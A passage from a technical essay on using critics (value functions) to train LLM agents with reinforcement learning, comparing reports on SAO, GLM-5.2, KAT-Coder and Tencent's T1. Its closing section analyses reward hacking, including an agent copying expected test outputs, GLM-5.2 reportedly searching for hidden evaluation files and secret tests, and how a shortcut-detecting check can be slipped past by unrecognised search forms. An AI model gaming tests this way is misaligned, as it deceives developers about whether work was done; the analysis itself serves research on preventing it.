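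The running mean is the most important comparison because it tests whether single attempts need a critic. Its baseline was the average of the last eight scores on the same problem. The critic scored clearly higher, but something other than a noisy baseline probably went wrong in the running-mean run. That run did slightly worse on AIME 2025 than the model had done before any reinforcement learning, and a noisy baseline should only slow learning.

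One possible explanation is the age of the scores. If each problem comes up once per pass through the data, eight scores take eight passes to collect, and the oldest come from a much weaker policy. Xu and Ding's running estimate, which discounts old scores, did about as well as GRPO in their own experiments. Hou and colleagues say that this estimate does worse than SAO, but their tables include only the simpler running mean. The 17.5-point gap therefore shows how badly one simple baseline did, but it is little evidence about the best alternative to a critic.

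### What is known about GLM-5.2

Hou and colleagues say that Z.ai used SAO to train GLM-5.2, and two of them worked on the method as interns there. SemiAnalysis, a research firm, lists "SAO (with compaction)" among the techniques behind GLM-5.2 and its successor, GLM-5.3. This is good evidence that a critic was used in training a model of this size.

It is unclear how much SAO contributed to GLM-5.2, because all of its published comparisons with GRPO used the 30-billion-parameter model, which is about 25 times smaller. Hou and colleagues warn that their conclusions may not carry over to smaller models or to shorter tasks with frequent rewards. They also have not tested whether SAO's lead over GRPO grows or shrinks in larger models.

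Comparing GLM versions can't settle this question either. According to Z.ai's project page, *GLM-5.2 & GLM-5.1 & GLM-5*, GLM-5.2 scored 81.0% on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks in a Linux terminal, compared with 62.0% for GLM-5.1. On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of software problems, it scored 62.1% compared with 58.4%. But Z.ai also made other large changes, any of which could have raised the scores. Its announcement, *GLM-5.2* (2026), describes a context of a million tokens, much more training on long coding attempts, and a way to select which earlier tokens the model attends to that takes less compute. The baseline also differs between the two sources, since the announcement gives GLM-5.1 a score of 63.5% on Terminal-Bench 2.1.

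### KAT-Coder's critic that sees the test results

In Kuaishou's system, the policy receives only what an agent would normally see, while the critic can also receive what the KwaiKAT team calls a *hindsight context*. This may include the final score, individual test results, differences between patches, and later turns. The developers discard the critic after training, so the finished agent doesn't need this information.

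Extra information can make a critic's task much easier. A critic that can read the correct patch doesn't have to work out the fix itself to judge whether the agent is editing the right file. *Le Critique* similarly gave a critic the solved Sudoku grid.

The critic can be discarded, but it gives the policy correct credit only if its extra information exists before the agent acts. A reference patch, the hidden tests and the solved grid all exist beforehand and stay the same whatever the agent chooses next, so a baseline that uses them leaves the average update unchanged, just as one that uses only the transcript does.

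The final score and the later turns depend on the agent's choice. Take the earlier choice between writing a test, which leads to success 60% of the time, and editing the code at once, which does so 40% of the time. With an ordinary critic, writing the test gets an average advantage of +0.10 at λ = 1. A critic that can read the next turn knows which choice the agent made. If it is accurate, it predicts 0.60 when the agent writes the test and 0.40 when it edits the code. Both actions then get an average advantage of zero, and the policy learns no preference. In general, if the extra information c reveals the action a, an accurate critic gives

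$$\mathbb{E}\left[R - V(s,c)\mid s,a\right] = Q(s,a) - Q(s,a) = 0$$

Lowering λ doesn't help, because the average change in the critic's prediction is then also zero. If the final score is the only reward and the critic receives it as input, the critic can output that score at every step, which makes every advantage zero. Such a hindsight critic would have an explained variance of 1, but the policy would learn nothing from it.

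KAT-Coder did learn, since its reward rose steadily during training. Its critic may have used the hindsight information only partly, or may not have received the items that cause the problem. The *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* lists what the context "may include" but doesn't specify what the critic received during the training run. Rewards for individual steps could also have preserved some of the signal.

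The developers measured the performance of the whole system and did not isolate the critic's effect by comparing it with an ordinary critic or with GRPO. KAT-Coder-V2.5 scored 65.2% on SWE-bench Pro, ahead of GLM-5.2 (62.1%) and behind Claude Opus 4.8 (69.2%). On Terminal-Bench 2.1, it scored 60.7%, well behind GLM-5.2 (77.9%). The final model had also learned to imitate five specialised models, so these scores only indirectly reflect the reinforcement learning that used the critic.

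Besides pass or fail, the reward included penalties for faulty or repeated tool calls, credit for finding the relevant files and for passing some of the tests, and scores from a judge model that checked for problems such as skipped tests. Some of these are process rewards, and their effect on the benchmark results can't be separated from the critic's.

When early training runs in the report crashed or improved slowly, the developers first blamed the algorithm and spent considerable effort tuning it. An audit then found that about 16% of attempts had at least one failure caused by the *sandbox*, the isolated environment where the agent's commands run. One group of faults corrupted the verifier's output for 6–7% of samples, in effect turning passes into failures or the reverse. After repairs, the overall error rate fell below 2%, and training collapsed about a tenth as often. A developer who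 had switched from GRPO to PPO at the same time could easily have credited the critic with this improvement.

### T1 and the cost of starting a critic from nothing

The report on Tencent's T1 gives the most detailed account of a large critic. Yang and colleagues trained T1 with PPO, using one attempt per task. They set λ = 1, so the critic serves only as a baseline. The critic is a full copy of the 122-billion-parameter model with a value head. It needs no additional processors because it takes turns with the policy on the same ones, and the software moves the idle model out of their memory. Each training step took about an hour. Sharing processors in this way partly addresses DeepSeek's objection that a critic needs too much memory, though the critic still takes extra computing time.

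Yang and colleagues began an earlier run without training the critic beforehand. Its explained variance started at −33.6 and stayed below zero for 30 of the 58 recorded steps, so a constant baseline would have been better for about half the run. They then discarded that run's policy and used its critic to start T1's main run. After two rounds of adjustment, the critic's explained variance never fell below zero and settled between 0.71 and 0.86.

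The reused critic still needed early training, which took place in another run. It then adapted quickly to new tasks, a new reward and a better policy, which suggests that some of its learning carried over. That would matter for agents that meet unfamiliar tasks. But because the two runs differed in tasks, reward and policy, the change from −33.6 to above 0.71 doesn't measure the effect of the warm-up alone.

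The new reward may also have made returns easier to predict, because it counted passed tests and the tasks have very different numbers of tests. Suppose that half the tasks have 4 tests, of which the agent passes 1 or 3, and half have 20, of which it passes 7 or 13, with all four results equally likely. A critic that distinguishes only between the two kinds of task, and always predicts the average return for each kind, has an explained variance of 0.76. An explained variance in this range can therefore come from a critic whose predictions don't depend on how well a particular attempt is going. Yang and colleagues don't report how well their critic distinguishes between attempts at the same task.

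### When a better critic doesn't help

Yang and colleagues found in earlier runs with a 27-billion-parameter model that a better critic doesn't necessarily lead to a better policy. Increasing the critic's learning rate from 10 to 20 times the policy's raised explained variance from −39 to +0.11. A faster-learning critic reached positive explained variance by step 30 instead of step 50, but the policy's reward stayed flat.

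They conclude that the tasks and the reward were the obstacle. If the agent nearly always fails a task and the reward is pass or fail, nearly all the returns are zero. A critic that predicts zero everywhere is then nearly always right, and nearly all the advantages are zero too. The agent may repair three of four faults in one attempt and none in another, but both attempts return zero and the critic predicts zero for both.

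This also limits how much a critic can help when every attempt fails. Even if T1's critic assigned higher values as a failed attempt made progress, the policy couldn't learn from that progress at λ = 1.

The result doesn't show that critics are useless, because an explained variance of 0.11 is low and a much better critic might have raised the reward. Yang and colleagues recommend checking the critic and the policy separately, and examining the tasks and the verifier if only the critic improves.

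### Counting the tests that pass

Yang and colleagues responded by replacing pass or fail with the number of passed tests P on a fixed scale:

$$r = \frac{P}{20}$$

They call this a dense process reward, but it arrives only once, after the attempt. It makes the final score more detailed, but the critic still has to estimate how much each step contributed.

The reward is the number of tests passed divided by 20, however many tests the task has. An agent that passes 10 of 20 tests gets 0.5, while one that passes 2 of 4 gets 0.1. Yang and colleagues gave harder tasks more tests, with each test representing roughly the same amount of work. They chose 20 because about 90% of the tasks have no more tests than that, and they kept it fixed so that the critic's targets would have the same meaning throughout the run.

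This reward can be higher for a failed task than for a completed one, whereas the benchmark counts only complete solutions. An agent that passes 12 of 20 tests but fails the task earns 0.6, while one that completes a task with four tests, the median number, earns 0.2. If the record of individual tests is missing, the software falls back on pass or fail, and completing the same four-test task earns 1. In a sample of tasks, 93% had such records, so this inconsistency probably affected a minority of attempts.

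T1 nevertheless got better at completing tasks. Its success rate on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1 rose from 49.4% to 64.0%, or from about 44 tasks to 57. The three main runs differed in several ways:

| Run | Starting score | Training tasks | Reward | Critic at the start | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First run | 43.8 | 14,601 | Pass or fail | Untrained | 47.2 |
| Larger task set | 49.4 | 37,484, unfiltered | Tests passed | Trained | 59.9 |
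| T1 | 49.4 | 15,000, filtered | Tests passed | Trained | 64.0 |

The first run gained 3.4 points and the second gained 10.5, but the starting model, tasks, reward and critic all changed between them. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they can't isolate the effect of the reward. The main difference between the second and third runs is the set of tasks, so better tasks may explain much of the last 4 points.

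The 64.0% score is also the best among 11 checkpoints that Yang and colleagues tested on the same benchmark. Choosing the best one inflates the score somewhat, because results varied by about three tasks even when they retested the same checkpoint. Results on two other benchmarks provide some confirmation of the improvement. The success rate rose from 28.3% to 38.0% on Terminal-Bench Hard, and the average score rose from 23.6 to 27.9 on Long-Horizon Terminal-Bench, which gives partial credit.

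The improvement came with much longer attempts. In one evaluation, T1 averaged 94.4 turns, up from 31.5 before reinforcement learning. An agent may take more turns because it is persistent or because it has lost track of its work. In another of Tencent's runs, 98.3% of attempts to write a full summary during compaction failed because of a wrong setting. The agents then repeated earlier work, and the average number of turns rose from 22 to 30. No critic could have fixed this, because the information was missing from the text that the policy read.

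### How strong is T1's case against GRPO?

Yang and colleagues tried GRPO before they settled on PPO, using the same tasks, harness, reward and number of processors for both. With GRPO, the reward fluctuated without rising, and the model solved 46 of the 89 benchmark tasks (51.7%) at both step 10 and step 20. They tested no later GRPO checkpoints. With PPO, the model solved 50 tasks at step 10 and between 49 and 51 from step 20 to step 60, and the largest gains came at steps 70 and 110. The two methods can be compared only at steps 10 and 20, where PPO led by three to five tasks, not much more than the variation between repeated tests.

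PPO also benefited from a critic that had already learned from a separate run. A fair comparison would count that run's attempts and computing time toward PPO's total, or give GRPO the same amount for additional training.

Yang and colleagues attribute GRPO's weak result partly to groups in which every attempt fails and scores the same, but this explanation doesn't fit their experiment well. The GRPO run used the test-count reward, so failed attempts could get different scores, and a group gave no signal only if every attempt passed the same number of tests. Such ties can be common when a task has four tests, but they should be rarer than under a pass-or-fail reward. The other reasons they give, less variety and long waits for the slowest attempt, still apply.

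### What three similar decisions are worth as evidence

The three developers' decisions to use critics aren't entirely independent evidence that agents need them, because Tencent built T1 on slime, the training software that Z.ai developed for its GLM models. Developers also tend to publish the runs that worked, so the number of teams that tried a critic and went back to GRPO is unknown.

Their benchmark scores can't settle the matter either, because changing the harness alone can shift a score by more than SAO's lead over GRPO. In Yang and colleagues' comparison, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 63.8% on Terminal-Bench 2.1 with the harness they used for T1 and 70.1% with Claude Code. Of the models compared, only T1 had trained with the first harness. For GLM-5.2 on the same benchmark, Z.ai reports 81.0% and the KAT-Coder report gives 77.9%.

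The reports are better evidence that critics are practical than that they outperform GRPO, which could have done equally well with the same effort. Developers can train a critic as large as a 122-billion-parameter policy, keep it stable through long runs, and use it to learn from single attempts that would be awkward to group. That removes some of the reasons developers had dropped critics.

These reports provide much less evidence for using a critic's predictions in place of the outcome. T1 and SAO use their critics mainly as baselines, and both wait for a verifier to score the finished attempt. To test whether the critic itself improves results, a developer would need two matched runs with large agents, one with the critic and one with a well-tuned running estimate for each task. Both runs would have to continue well past step 400, where SAO's lead over GRPO first appeared.

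## Tests of learning from single attempts and changing rewards

T1 and GLM-5.2 were trained on single attempts by choice. Any task could be rerun, and every finished attempt got a score. An agent that learns while people use it may have neither advantage. It can't take back an email it has sent, its users change their minds, and often nobody tells it whether its work was good.

Such an agent would need at least six things, and a critic supplies only some of them:

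| Requirement | Does a critic supply it? |
|---|---|
| Learning from attempts that nobody can repeat | Yes, by providing a baseline, but simpler baselines can do this too |
| Following changes in the reward or the environment | Partly, once it has learned from scores given after the change |
| Judging unfamiliar tasks | Only as far as its predictions generalise |
| Getting a reward in the first place | No |
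| Exploring new behaviour | No, it can only assess what the agent has tried |
| Keeping old skills | No |

### A writing task with changing tastes

Hou and colleagues tested the first two requirements with SAO in a simulation of online learning. The policy, again Qwen3-30B-A3B, chooses one of three styles named in its prompt and writes a text in that style. GLM-4.7, an earlier model from Z.ai, scores the text 0 or 1 for quality and 0 or 1 for style. The reward is the product of the two scores, so a text earns 1 only if both scores are 1.

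The preferred style changes twice during training, from cute to *chuunibyou* (the grandiose manner of a teenager who imagines having secret powers) and then to classical. The third option is an academic style in the first two phases and the classical style in the last.

For comparison, Hou and colleagues trained the policy with a running mean of the last 128 rewards instead of a critic. Their curves show that both methods recovered after each change, but SAO recovered faster and settled at a higher reward. On prompts held out from training, SAO's policy quickly switched from the old style to the new one.

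They attribute the slower recovery to the running mean, which still includes rewards from before the change. This may not be the main reason. If the writing task used the same batch size as their maths experiments, 128 rewards would be a single batch, and the old rewards would be gone after one update. The critic also has to learn about the change from new scores, although it gets two updates for each policy update.

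Another possible reason is that a critic can adjust its predictions to a text's style. Suppose the judge now rewards the chuunibyou style, but the policy still writes 80% of its texts in the cute style. If none of the cute texts pass and 90% of the chuunibyou texts do, the overall success rate is 18%. With an up-to-date running mean as the baseline, every token gets an advantage of −0.18 in a cute text and +0.82 in a successful chuunibyou text. A critic that has learned the new reward predicts 0.18 at the start, then 0 or 0.90 once the style is apparent. At λ = 1, which SAO's setting approaches, the choice of style still gets −0.18 or +0.82. But the tokens after it get 0 in the cute text and +0.10 in the successful chuunibyou text, so they add much less noise.

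The simulation shows that a critic can keep up with a changing reward when a judge scores every attempt. The test is easy in other respects. The agent writes one text and never acts in an environment. The prompt lists all three options, so adapting means choosing a different one. Real users would often give no score, or would disagree with one another. Hou and colleagues describe the study as a controlled simulation and say that learning from real users would require stronger safeguards, monitoring and a privacy review.

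The running mean is also a weak method to compare against. A stronger one would compute its baseline from the current batch alone, so earlier rewards would not affect it.

### Single attempts without a critic

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *FlashREINFORCE*, use exactly this baseline. Their method makes one attempt at each of 128 tasks and subtracts the average of the 128 scores from each score. It has no critic and no groups. Two further rules keep training stable:

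- If the policy's probabilities for the tokens in an attempt have changed too much since the agent wrote them, the method discards the whole attempt. SAO, by contrast, leaves out single tokens.
- The loss is averaged within each attempt first and then across attempts, so long attempts don't count for more than short ones.

The second rule matters because failed attempts are often longer. Suppose two attempts succeed with 1,000 tokens each and two fail with 3,000 tokens each. The batch's average reward is 0.5, so successes get +0.5 and failures −0.5. If every token counts equally, the failures have three times the weight of the successes. When Hu and colleagues switched a run to equal weight per token, the share of answers cut off at the length limit rose from 18.8% to 45.3% within about 150 updates. A similar imbalance might explain why SAO's running-mean version did so badly in maths, if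 its loss also gave long attempts more weight.

FlashREINFORCE remained stable for 6,000 updates with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and for 1,450 updates with Qwen3-30B-A3B. The smaller model's average score on two years of AIME rose from 21.7% to 33.7%. Hu and colleagues also compared FlashREINFORCE with a group-based method that used the same loss, data and total number of attempts, but made four attempts at each of 32 problems. Over 30 evaluations, the single-attempt version scored 0.43 points higher on average. In the seven evaluations after update 3,000, the group-based version was ahead by 0.22 points. Both differences are smaller than the usual change from one evaluation to the next.

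This comparison favored the batch average, because the policy could initially solve each training problem between 20% and 80% of the time. If success rates are spread evenly over that range, knowing each problem's exact rate would remove only 12% of the variance in scores. If half the problems had a success rate of 5% and half had 95%, it would remove 81%. A deployed agent is likely to face a mixture more like the second, where a critic or another task-specific baseline would help more.

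The policy also attempted each of the 1,460 problems more than 500 times on average over 6,000 updates. The baseline doesn't depend on this repetition, but the policy may have benefited from it. The result therefore shows that an agent can learn without several attempts at a task in the same batch, but not that it can learn from tasks it sees only once.

The tests don't include long agent tasks either. The longest are ALFWorld's simulated household tasks, with at most 50 actions. A 7-billion-parameter model succeeded on 98.3% of tasks in familiar rooms and 96.5% in new ones. With a critic, VETTA reached a slightly lower 95.5% using a model of the same size, although the setups differ. The other agent experiments allow up to 10 turns with a Python tool. Hu and colleagues leave longer tasks, such as operating a desktop computer, to future work. They didn't compare their method with SAO, and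 they acknowledge that a critic can refine how credit is assigned across the turns of a task.

FlashREINFORCE therefore weakens the argument that learning from single attempts requires a critic. Its baseline works only for a developer who can pool attempts from many tasks, but a company with many users could easily do that. A critic would still have an advantage if tasks vary widely in difficulty, or if attempts are long enough that it matters which steps get credit for the result.

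### Predicting success on new tasks

A critic can help with unfamiliar tasks only if its predictions stay accurate on them. In *V0*, Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2026) tested this for predictions made at the start of a task. They trained an ordinary critic alongside three policies while the policies learned maths. They then measured how often the critic scored a problem the policy usually solved higher than one the policy usually failed, where guessing gives 0.5.

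The V0 model doesn't need retraining when the policy changes, because its input includes 256 problems that the policy recently attempted, along with the results. If the policy gets stronger, those results improve. V0 compares a new problem with the 256 and predicts the policy's chance of success.

| Policy | Ordinary critic, standard test | Ordinary critic, new problems | V0, standard test | V0, new problems |
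|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen 1.5B | 0.840 | 0.560 | 0.913 | 0.710 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.898 | 0.512 | 0.904 | 0.689 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.830 | 0.527 | 0.879 | 0.693 |

In the standard test, a problem could already have appeared in the critic's training with an earlier version of the policy. On problems that had never appeared in training, the three ordinary critics had mean squared errors of 0.267, 0.474 and 0.583. All three did worse than a critic that always predicts 0.5, whose error can't exceed 0.25.

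This is strong evidence that a critic can memorise tasks, but it doesn't show that every critic will. After initial training, the ordinary critic went through each new set of only 200 to 800 examples five times. By contrast, the critic that Chen and colleagues compared with problem averages was only slightly less accurate on new maths problems than on familiar ones. Developers who want a critic for unfamiliar tasks would at least need to test it on tasks it wasn't trained on, because its accuracy during training can be misleading.

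V0 generalised better, and according to its developers its accuracy remained stable on harder maths and on science questions. But with a score of about 0.7, it still ranks about three pairs in ten wrongly. V0 also predicts only from the task description, so it can't tell a good step from a bad one. For an agent, it could provide a baseline for a task that comes up only once, but it couldn't assign credit to individual turns.

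*V0.5* (2026), the follow-up by Zhang, Sun and colleagues, uses these predictions in training. The policy makes a few attempts at each problem, and a rule combines their average success rate with V0's prediction to set a baseline. With four attempts, the rule keeps the prediction as the baseline if the observed success rate is within 25 percentage points of it. Suppose V0 predicts 50%. If one attempt in four succeeds, the baseline stays at 50%. If none succeeds, the baseline drops to 12.5%, and all four failures get a small negative credit, whereas GRPO would give them zero.

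With four or eight attempts per problem, this method did better than GRPO with 16, at the same total number of attempts per update. With one or two attempts, training failed to converge. A single attempt has an observed success rate of either 0% or 100%, so one failure makes the rule discount even a correct prediction of 75% and lower the baseline to 33%. The rule, rather than V0's predictions, may therefore have caused the failure to converge, but it occurred in the situation that an agent learning in use would face.

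It is less clear how well critics generalise during a task. The essay *Are Value Functions Generalizable?* adapts ArCHer, the method that gives credit to whole turns, to agents on live websites. This setting is demanding for a critic because the same click can have different results, depending on network delays, updated content or experiments that the site is running on its visitors. Some sites also block automated visitors, so the agent fails however well it acts. The essay explains the method but reports no results, so it does not show whether the critic generalises.

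The method could also make generalisation worse by training the critic on a batch before using its updated predictions to assign credit in the same batch. Schulman and colleagues warned against this order because a critic that has memorised the batch gives every turn zero credit.

### Judges that replace the verifier

Without a verifier, the reward has to come from another source. One option is a model that has learned to judge results.

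The most relevant experiment is in *Verify Less, Evolve More* (2026), which studies agents that propose ideas for improving machine-learning systems. The researchers trained a critic to judge these ideas without running the experiments normally needed to test them. They then froze the critic and used its judgments as the only reward in GRPO. The policy, a 35-billion-parameter version of Qwen3.5, still improved, most clearly on a graph-generation task. Taking 16 judgments per idea made the reward more reliable than taking one.

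The paper gives more detailed results for a setup that uses the critic but still relies partly on the verifier. On tasks about language models, the score of a 9-billion-parameter policy rose from 9.24 to 12.04, compared with 12.17 when every idea was tested. The score of a 35-billion-parameter policy rose from 11.94 to 12.62, compared with 12.90. The critic thus preserved about 96% of the gain from testing every idea for the smaller policy and 71% for the larger one. Two comparisons don't establish a trend, but a critic might well be less useful to a policy nearly as capable as the critic.

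The policy learned without a verifier during its training, which most critics haven't made possible. But this doesn't show that the learning could continue indefinitely. The critic was frozen, so it couldn't be updated if the policy began producing ideas unlike those the critic had learned to judge. The tests that varied the number of judgments also ran for only 40 training steps.

Two other papers describe how to train judges of this kind. *SWE-Critix* (2026) trains a language model to read a coding agent's attempt and decide whether it fixed the problem. The judge learns first from a stronger model's explanations of how successful and failed attempts differ, then by reinforcement learning, with unit test results as the correct answers. *VeriCUA* (2026) trains a judge for agents that operate graphical interfaces. This judge can request checks of the computer's final state before giving a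 verdict, and its reward depends on whether the verdict is correct.

Both judges could score attempts that have no tests, which would be a real gain, but they still rely on an external verifier at an earlier stage. Whether they work on a new kind of task again depends on generalisation, and developers would have no tests there to reveal the judges' mistakes.

### Feedback from people using the agent

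An agent's users provide another kind of reward when they correct it, ask the same question again or accept its work. Cursor already trains on such signals, as described at the start. *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) presents a general system for doing this. After each action, the system uses what happens next, such as a user's reply or a program's output, to assess how good the action was. Less often, it can also extract a hint about what the agent should have done, which can guide the choice of single tokens. The agent continues to serve users while it learns.

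In this setup, the reply provides feedback on a single turn, so the system may not need a critic to learn that its last action was wrong. A critic would be more useful for delayed effects. If a user finds an error in a report an hour later, their reply doesn't show which of 50 earlier actions introduced it.

*The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) trains models on real conversations and reports clear improvements over its baselines when measured for individual users. But the set of conversations was fixed, so the updated model never influenced the feedback it learned from. The paper predicts "major gains" from continual learning during use, but leaves this to future work.

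*UserRL* (2025) compares ways of assigning rewards in eight environments with simulated users. Scoring the attempt as a whole worked better than giving different rewards to different turns. This suggests that more detailed feedback isn't always better, although these were process rewards and not a critic's credit. The trained agents also did well with other simulated users and, in some evaluations, with real users.

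None of these results shows that a learned critic helps an agent learn from real users. The missing experiment would give an agent a stream of real requests, each only once, and compare a critic with a batch average on the same feedback.

### Goals that the reward leaves out

A better critic doesn't help if the reward itself is incomplete. In the writing task, the judge scores quality and style. Suppose readers also want the text to be factually accurate, but the judge doesn't check this. Call the judge's score R and the unmeasured value of accuracy M. Readers care about R + M, but the critic learns

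$$V(s) = \mathbb{E}[R \mid s]$$

M doesn't appear in the critic's training targets. An accurate text and an invented one both have a target of 1 if they pass. The training data would be the same whether readers cared about accuracy, didn't care about it, or preferred invention, so the critic can't learn from the data which of these is the case.

There are two partial exceptions. First, if accurate texts pass more often, perhaps because they seem more coherent, the critic will assign them higher values to that extent. Second, a critic built from a language model initially contains some information about what people want, but training rewards it only for predicting R, so nothing in training preserves that information where R doesn't depend on it. With enough data, making the critic more accurate brings its predictions closer to the expected score, not to what readers want.

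Here the reward could rise as intended while accuracy stayed the same or got worse. This limit differs from the one in Tencent's runs, where a more accurate critic didn't raise the reward.

### Exploring and remembering

A critic can assess only the behaviour that the agent has tried. Suppose a user starts to prefer a style that the policy produces once in 1,000 texts. About 88% of batches of 128 texts would contain no text in that style. Until one appears, an accurate critic predicts 0 for every text, so the policy has nothing to learn from.

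An outdated running mean can be better here. If it is still 0.9, every text in the old style gets an advantage of −0.9, which shifts probability towards other styles even before one of them succeeds. This hardly mattered in SAO's simulation, because the prompt named the new style. *V0.5* reports that its policy kept more variety in its choices than GRPO's did, and attributes this to less noise in training. That variety might preserve some exploration, but it doesn't direct the agent towards anything new.

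Forgetting has received even less attention in these experiments. When the preferred style changed, the reward encouraged the policy to abandon the old one, and the preference never changed back. The simulation doesn't show whether the policy could still write well in the old style or how quickly it could return to it. An agent that works for several people would need to keep both styles and choose between them. A critic doesn't prevent forgetting, because each update changes parameters that old and new skills share. The critic may also forget how to judge tasks that no longer come up. V0 avoids this by taking recent results as input instead of training on them, but the policy can still forget.

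### The case for learning from experience

David Silver, who led the development of AlphaGo, and Richard Sutton made a broad case for this kind of learning in their 2025 essay *Welcome to the Era of Experience*. They argue that learning from human data can't take agents far beyond what people already know, so agents should learn over long periods from the consequences of their own actions. Rewards would come from measurements in the world, such as a user's heart rate for a fitness goal or exam results for a language course, rather than from a person judging an action in advance. Users could determine how the measurements count by stating their goals and giving feedback. Silver and Sutton also want researchers to return to value functions, because an agent with a months-long goal can't wait until the end to learn.

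Sutskever describes a similar aim in his interview with Patel. He argues that people have a foundation of skills and learn the rest as they go, so they aren't general intelligences in the sense of knowing how to do every job. He imagines a superintelligence as an eager, very capable 15-year-old who knows little at first and learns to be a programmer or a doctor. Such a system would still have to learn by trial and error after its release.

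The two arguments give good reasons to want agents that learn in use, but a critic solves only a small part of the problem. It could help an agent learn sooner from a distant exam result, but it couldn't discover that the exam was the wrong goal. Silver and Sutton's proposal depends on rewards from outside the agent, and someone still has to decide which measurements matter. Heart rate, for example, is easy to measure but doesn't show whether a fitness plan suits someone with an injured knee. User feedback can correct such omissions only if users notice them and respond.

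Sutskever himself gives the strongest argument against the idea that value functions explain human learning. Evolution could have given people a good sense of how well they are moving or driving, but mathematics and programming are too recent for it to have prepared people specifically for them, and people still learn them reliably. He concludes that people may have "better machine learning, period". If so, a critic would make an agent's practice more efficient but wouldn't give it people's ability to learn. Patel estimates that a new employee at Sutskever's company becomes productive within about six months. No experiment so far suggests that a better critic alone would let an agent learn a job from so little experience.

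## What critics change about reward hacking and oversight

A coding agent that copies the expected outputs from the test files into its program passes every test without fixing anything. This is *reward hacking*, which means earning a high score without doing what the score is meant to measure. Some researchers consider critics less prone to reward hacking than process rewards, because a critic used as a baseline gives the policy nothing new to exploit. But critics are also likely to help agents learn strategies that take many steps, including some that are hacks.

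### Why a baseline adds nothing to exploit

Process rewards encourage hacking because each one adds to the total that the policy maximises. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026), researchers trained a language model to write critiques of answers and gave it a process reward for critiques that resembled human ones. Late in training, the model began to repeat the same critiques, and its process reward rose while its outcome reward fell. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) warns that every extra reward component gives the policy something new to exploit. It cites work that attributes this kind of hacking mainly to summing the process rewards over an attempt. Using the lowest future reward instead of the sum reduces the problem, since repeating a good step then gains nothing.

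Shan and colleagues argue that critics avoid reward hacking altogether, even when they are imperfect, because their value estimates serve as a baseline and so don't change the expected objective. The argument holds at λ = 1, where errors in the baseline cancel out on average, so no behaviour becomes more attractive because the critic overrates it. However, Shan and colleagues didn't measure hacking in their experiments.

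The argument is weaker when λ is below 1. Suppose the critic overrates states in which the agent has just written a confident progress summary, predicting 0.70 when the true value is 0.40. At λ = 0, writing a summary in a state that the critic correctly values at 0.40 gets a credit of +0.30, although it achieves nothing. If the agent then goes back to work, that action gets −0.30 because the prediction returns to 0.40, while writing a second summary gets 0, so the policy learns to write summaries and to keep writing them.

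Even so, this is less dangerous than a process reward. Extra steps can't raise an attempt's total credit, so the agent can't collect a bonus for each summary it writes. The critic also keeps learning from final scores. As summaries become common, its prediction for them should fall towards 0.40, which removes the incentive. A frozen process reward model isn't corrected this way. The argument therefore applies fully to T1 and almost fully to SAO. It applies to Truncated PPO only with this qualification, because most tokens there get their credit from the critic's predictions.

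Behaviour can also change when the objective stays the same. *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) argues that hacking arises from updates drifting in directions that raise the score without improving task performance, as well as from flawed rewards. If so, models trained with two methods that have the same average update could still hack at different rates because one method is noisier.

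### How a critic could speed up an exploit

The baseline argument concerns new loopholes, but a critic does nothing about the ones the verifier already has. As Yang and colleagues put it, the critic learns to predict whatever return the reward function assigns. If a shortcut passes the tests, the critic assigns higher value to the steps that lead to it.

Suppose the developers left the test files where the agent can find them. The agent starts by reading the source code 90% of the time, and then fixes the bug in 30% of attempts. The other 10% of the time, it searches for the test files and finds them. After finding them, it copies the expected outputs 20% of the time, which always passes, and otherwise tries to fix the bug with the same 30% chance of success. The value after the search is 0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 0.44, and the value at the start is 0.9 × 0.3 + 0.1 × 0.44 = 0.314.

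| Action | Value before | Value after | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the source code | 0.314 | 0.30 | −0.014 |
| Search for the test files | 0.314 | 0.44 | +0.126 |
| After the search, copy the outputs | 0.44 | 1.00 | +0.56 |
| After the search, try to fix the bug | 0.44 | 0.30 | −0.14 |

These advantages are correct and come from a perfect critic, but they train the agent to cheat. The two steps also reinforce each other. Once the agent copies the outputs in 90% of the attempts where it finds them, the value after the search is 0.93, and the advantage of searching rises to +0.57.

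Training without a critic also favours the exploit on average, but the credit it assigns is noisier. If the baseline is the task's success rate of 0.314, a search gets +0.686 when the attempt passes and −0.314 when it fails. The agent would have to search about 60 times before the average credit was two standard errors above zero, and at first it searches in only one attempt in ten. At λ = 0, a correct critic gives the search +0.126 every time, even when the agent never uses what it found and the attempt fails. A critic trained on many tasks might also have learned from other tasks that access to the expected outputs tends to precede success, and could credit the search on a task where no attempt has yet exploited that access.

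At λ = 1 this advantage disappears for the first step, because the search gets the final score minus 0.314 with or without a critic. The concern therefore applies mainly to bootstrapping, where critics are also expected to help most with honest work. Critic-free methods can also learn exploits quickly. If the agent can't solve a task honestly but a rare attempt cheats, GRPO gives that attempt a large advantage, including every step that led to the cheating.

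No published experiment appears to have compared hacking rates with and without a critic, so the concern that critics speed up exploits is untested. Yang and colleagues' comparison of PPO and GRPO didn't include hacking rates. According to *Top Agentic Performance, Low Cost*, GLM-5.2 hacked its training tasks more often than GLM-5.1 did, and Z.ai had switched from GRPO to PPO in between. This is consistent with the concern, but GLM-5.2 also trained on long agentic tasks, which offer more opportunities to cheat, and a more capable model may be better at finding them. One could test this by planting the same two-step loophole in every training task and counting how many attempts pass before the exploit becomes common, both with GRPO and with a critic at several values of λ.

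### Checks during training

GLM-5.2's hacks resembled the one in the example. The Decoder reports that the model downloaded solutions from GitHub, looked for hidden evaluation files, and chained commands to find secret test cases and feed them into a solution script. Z.ai responded with a two-stage check. A rule-based filter flags suspicious tool calls, and a language model then judges whether each flagged call is a shortcut. If it is, the system blocks the call, returns dummy data, and lets the attempt continue.

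The check works on the environment, so it needs no change to the critic. If it catches nine searches in ten, the average value after a search drops from 0.44 to 0.314, and the advantage of searching from +0.126 to about +0.013. A critic that keeps learning from final scores will learn these lower values. However, a form of search that the check never recognises still leads to a value of 0.44, so training favours that form over the others.

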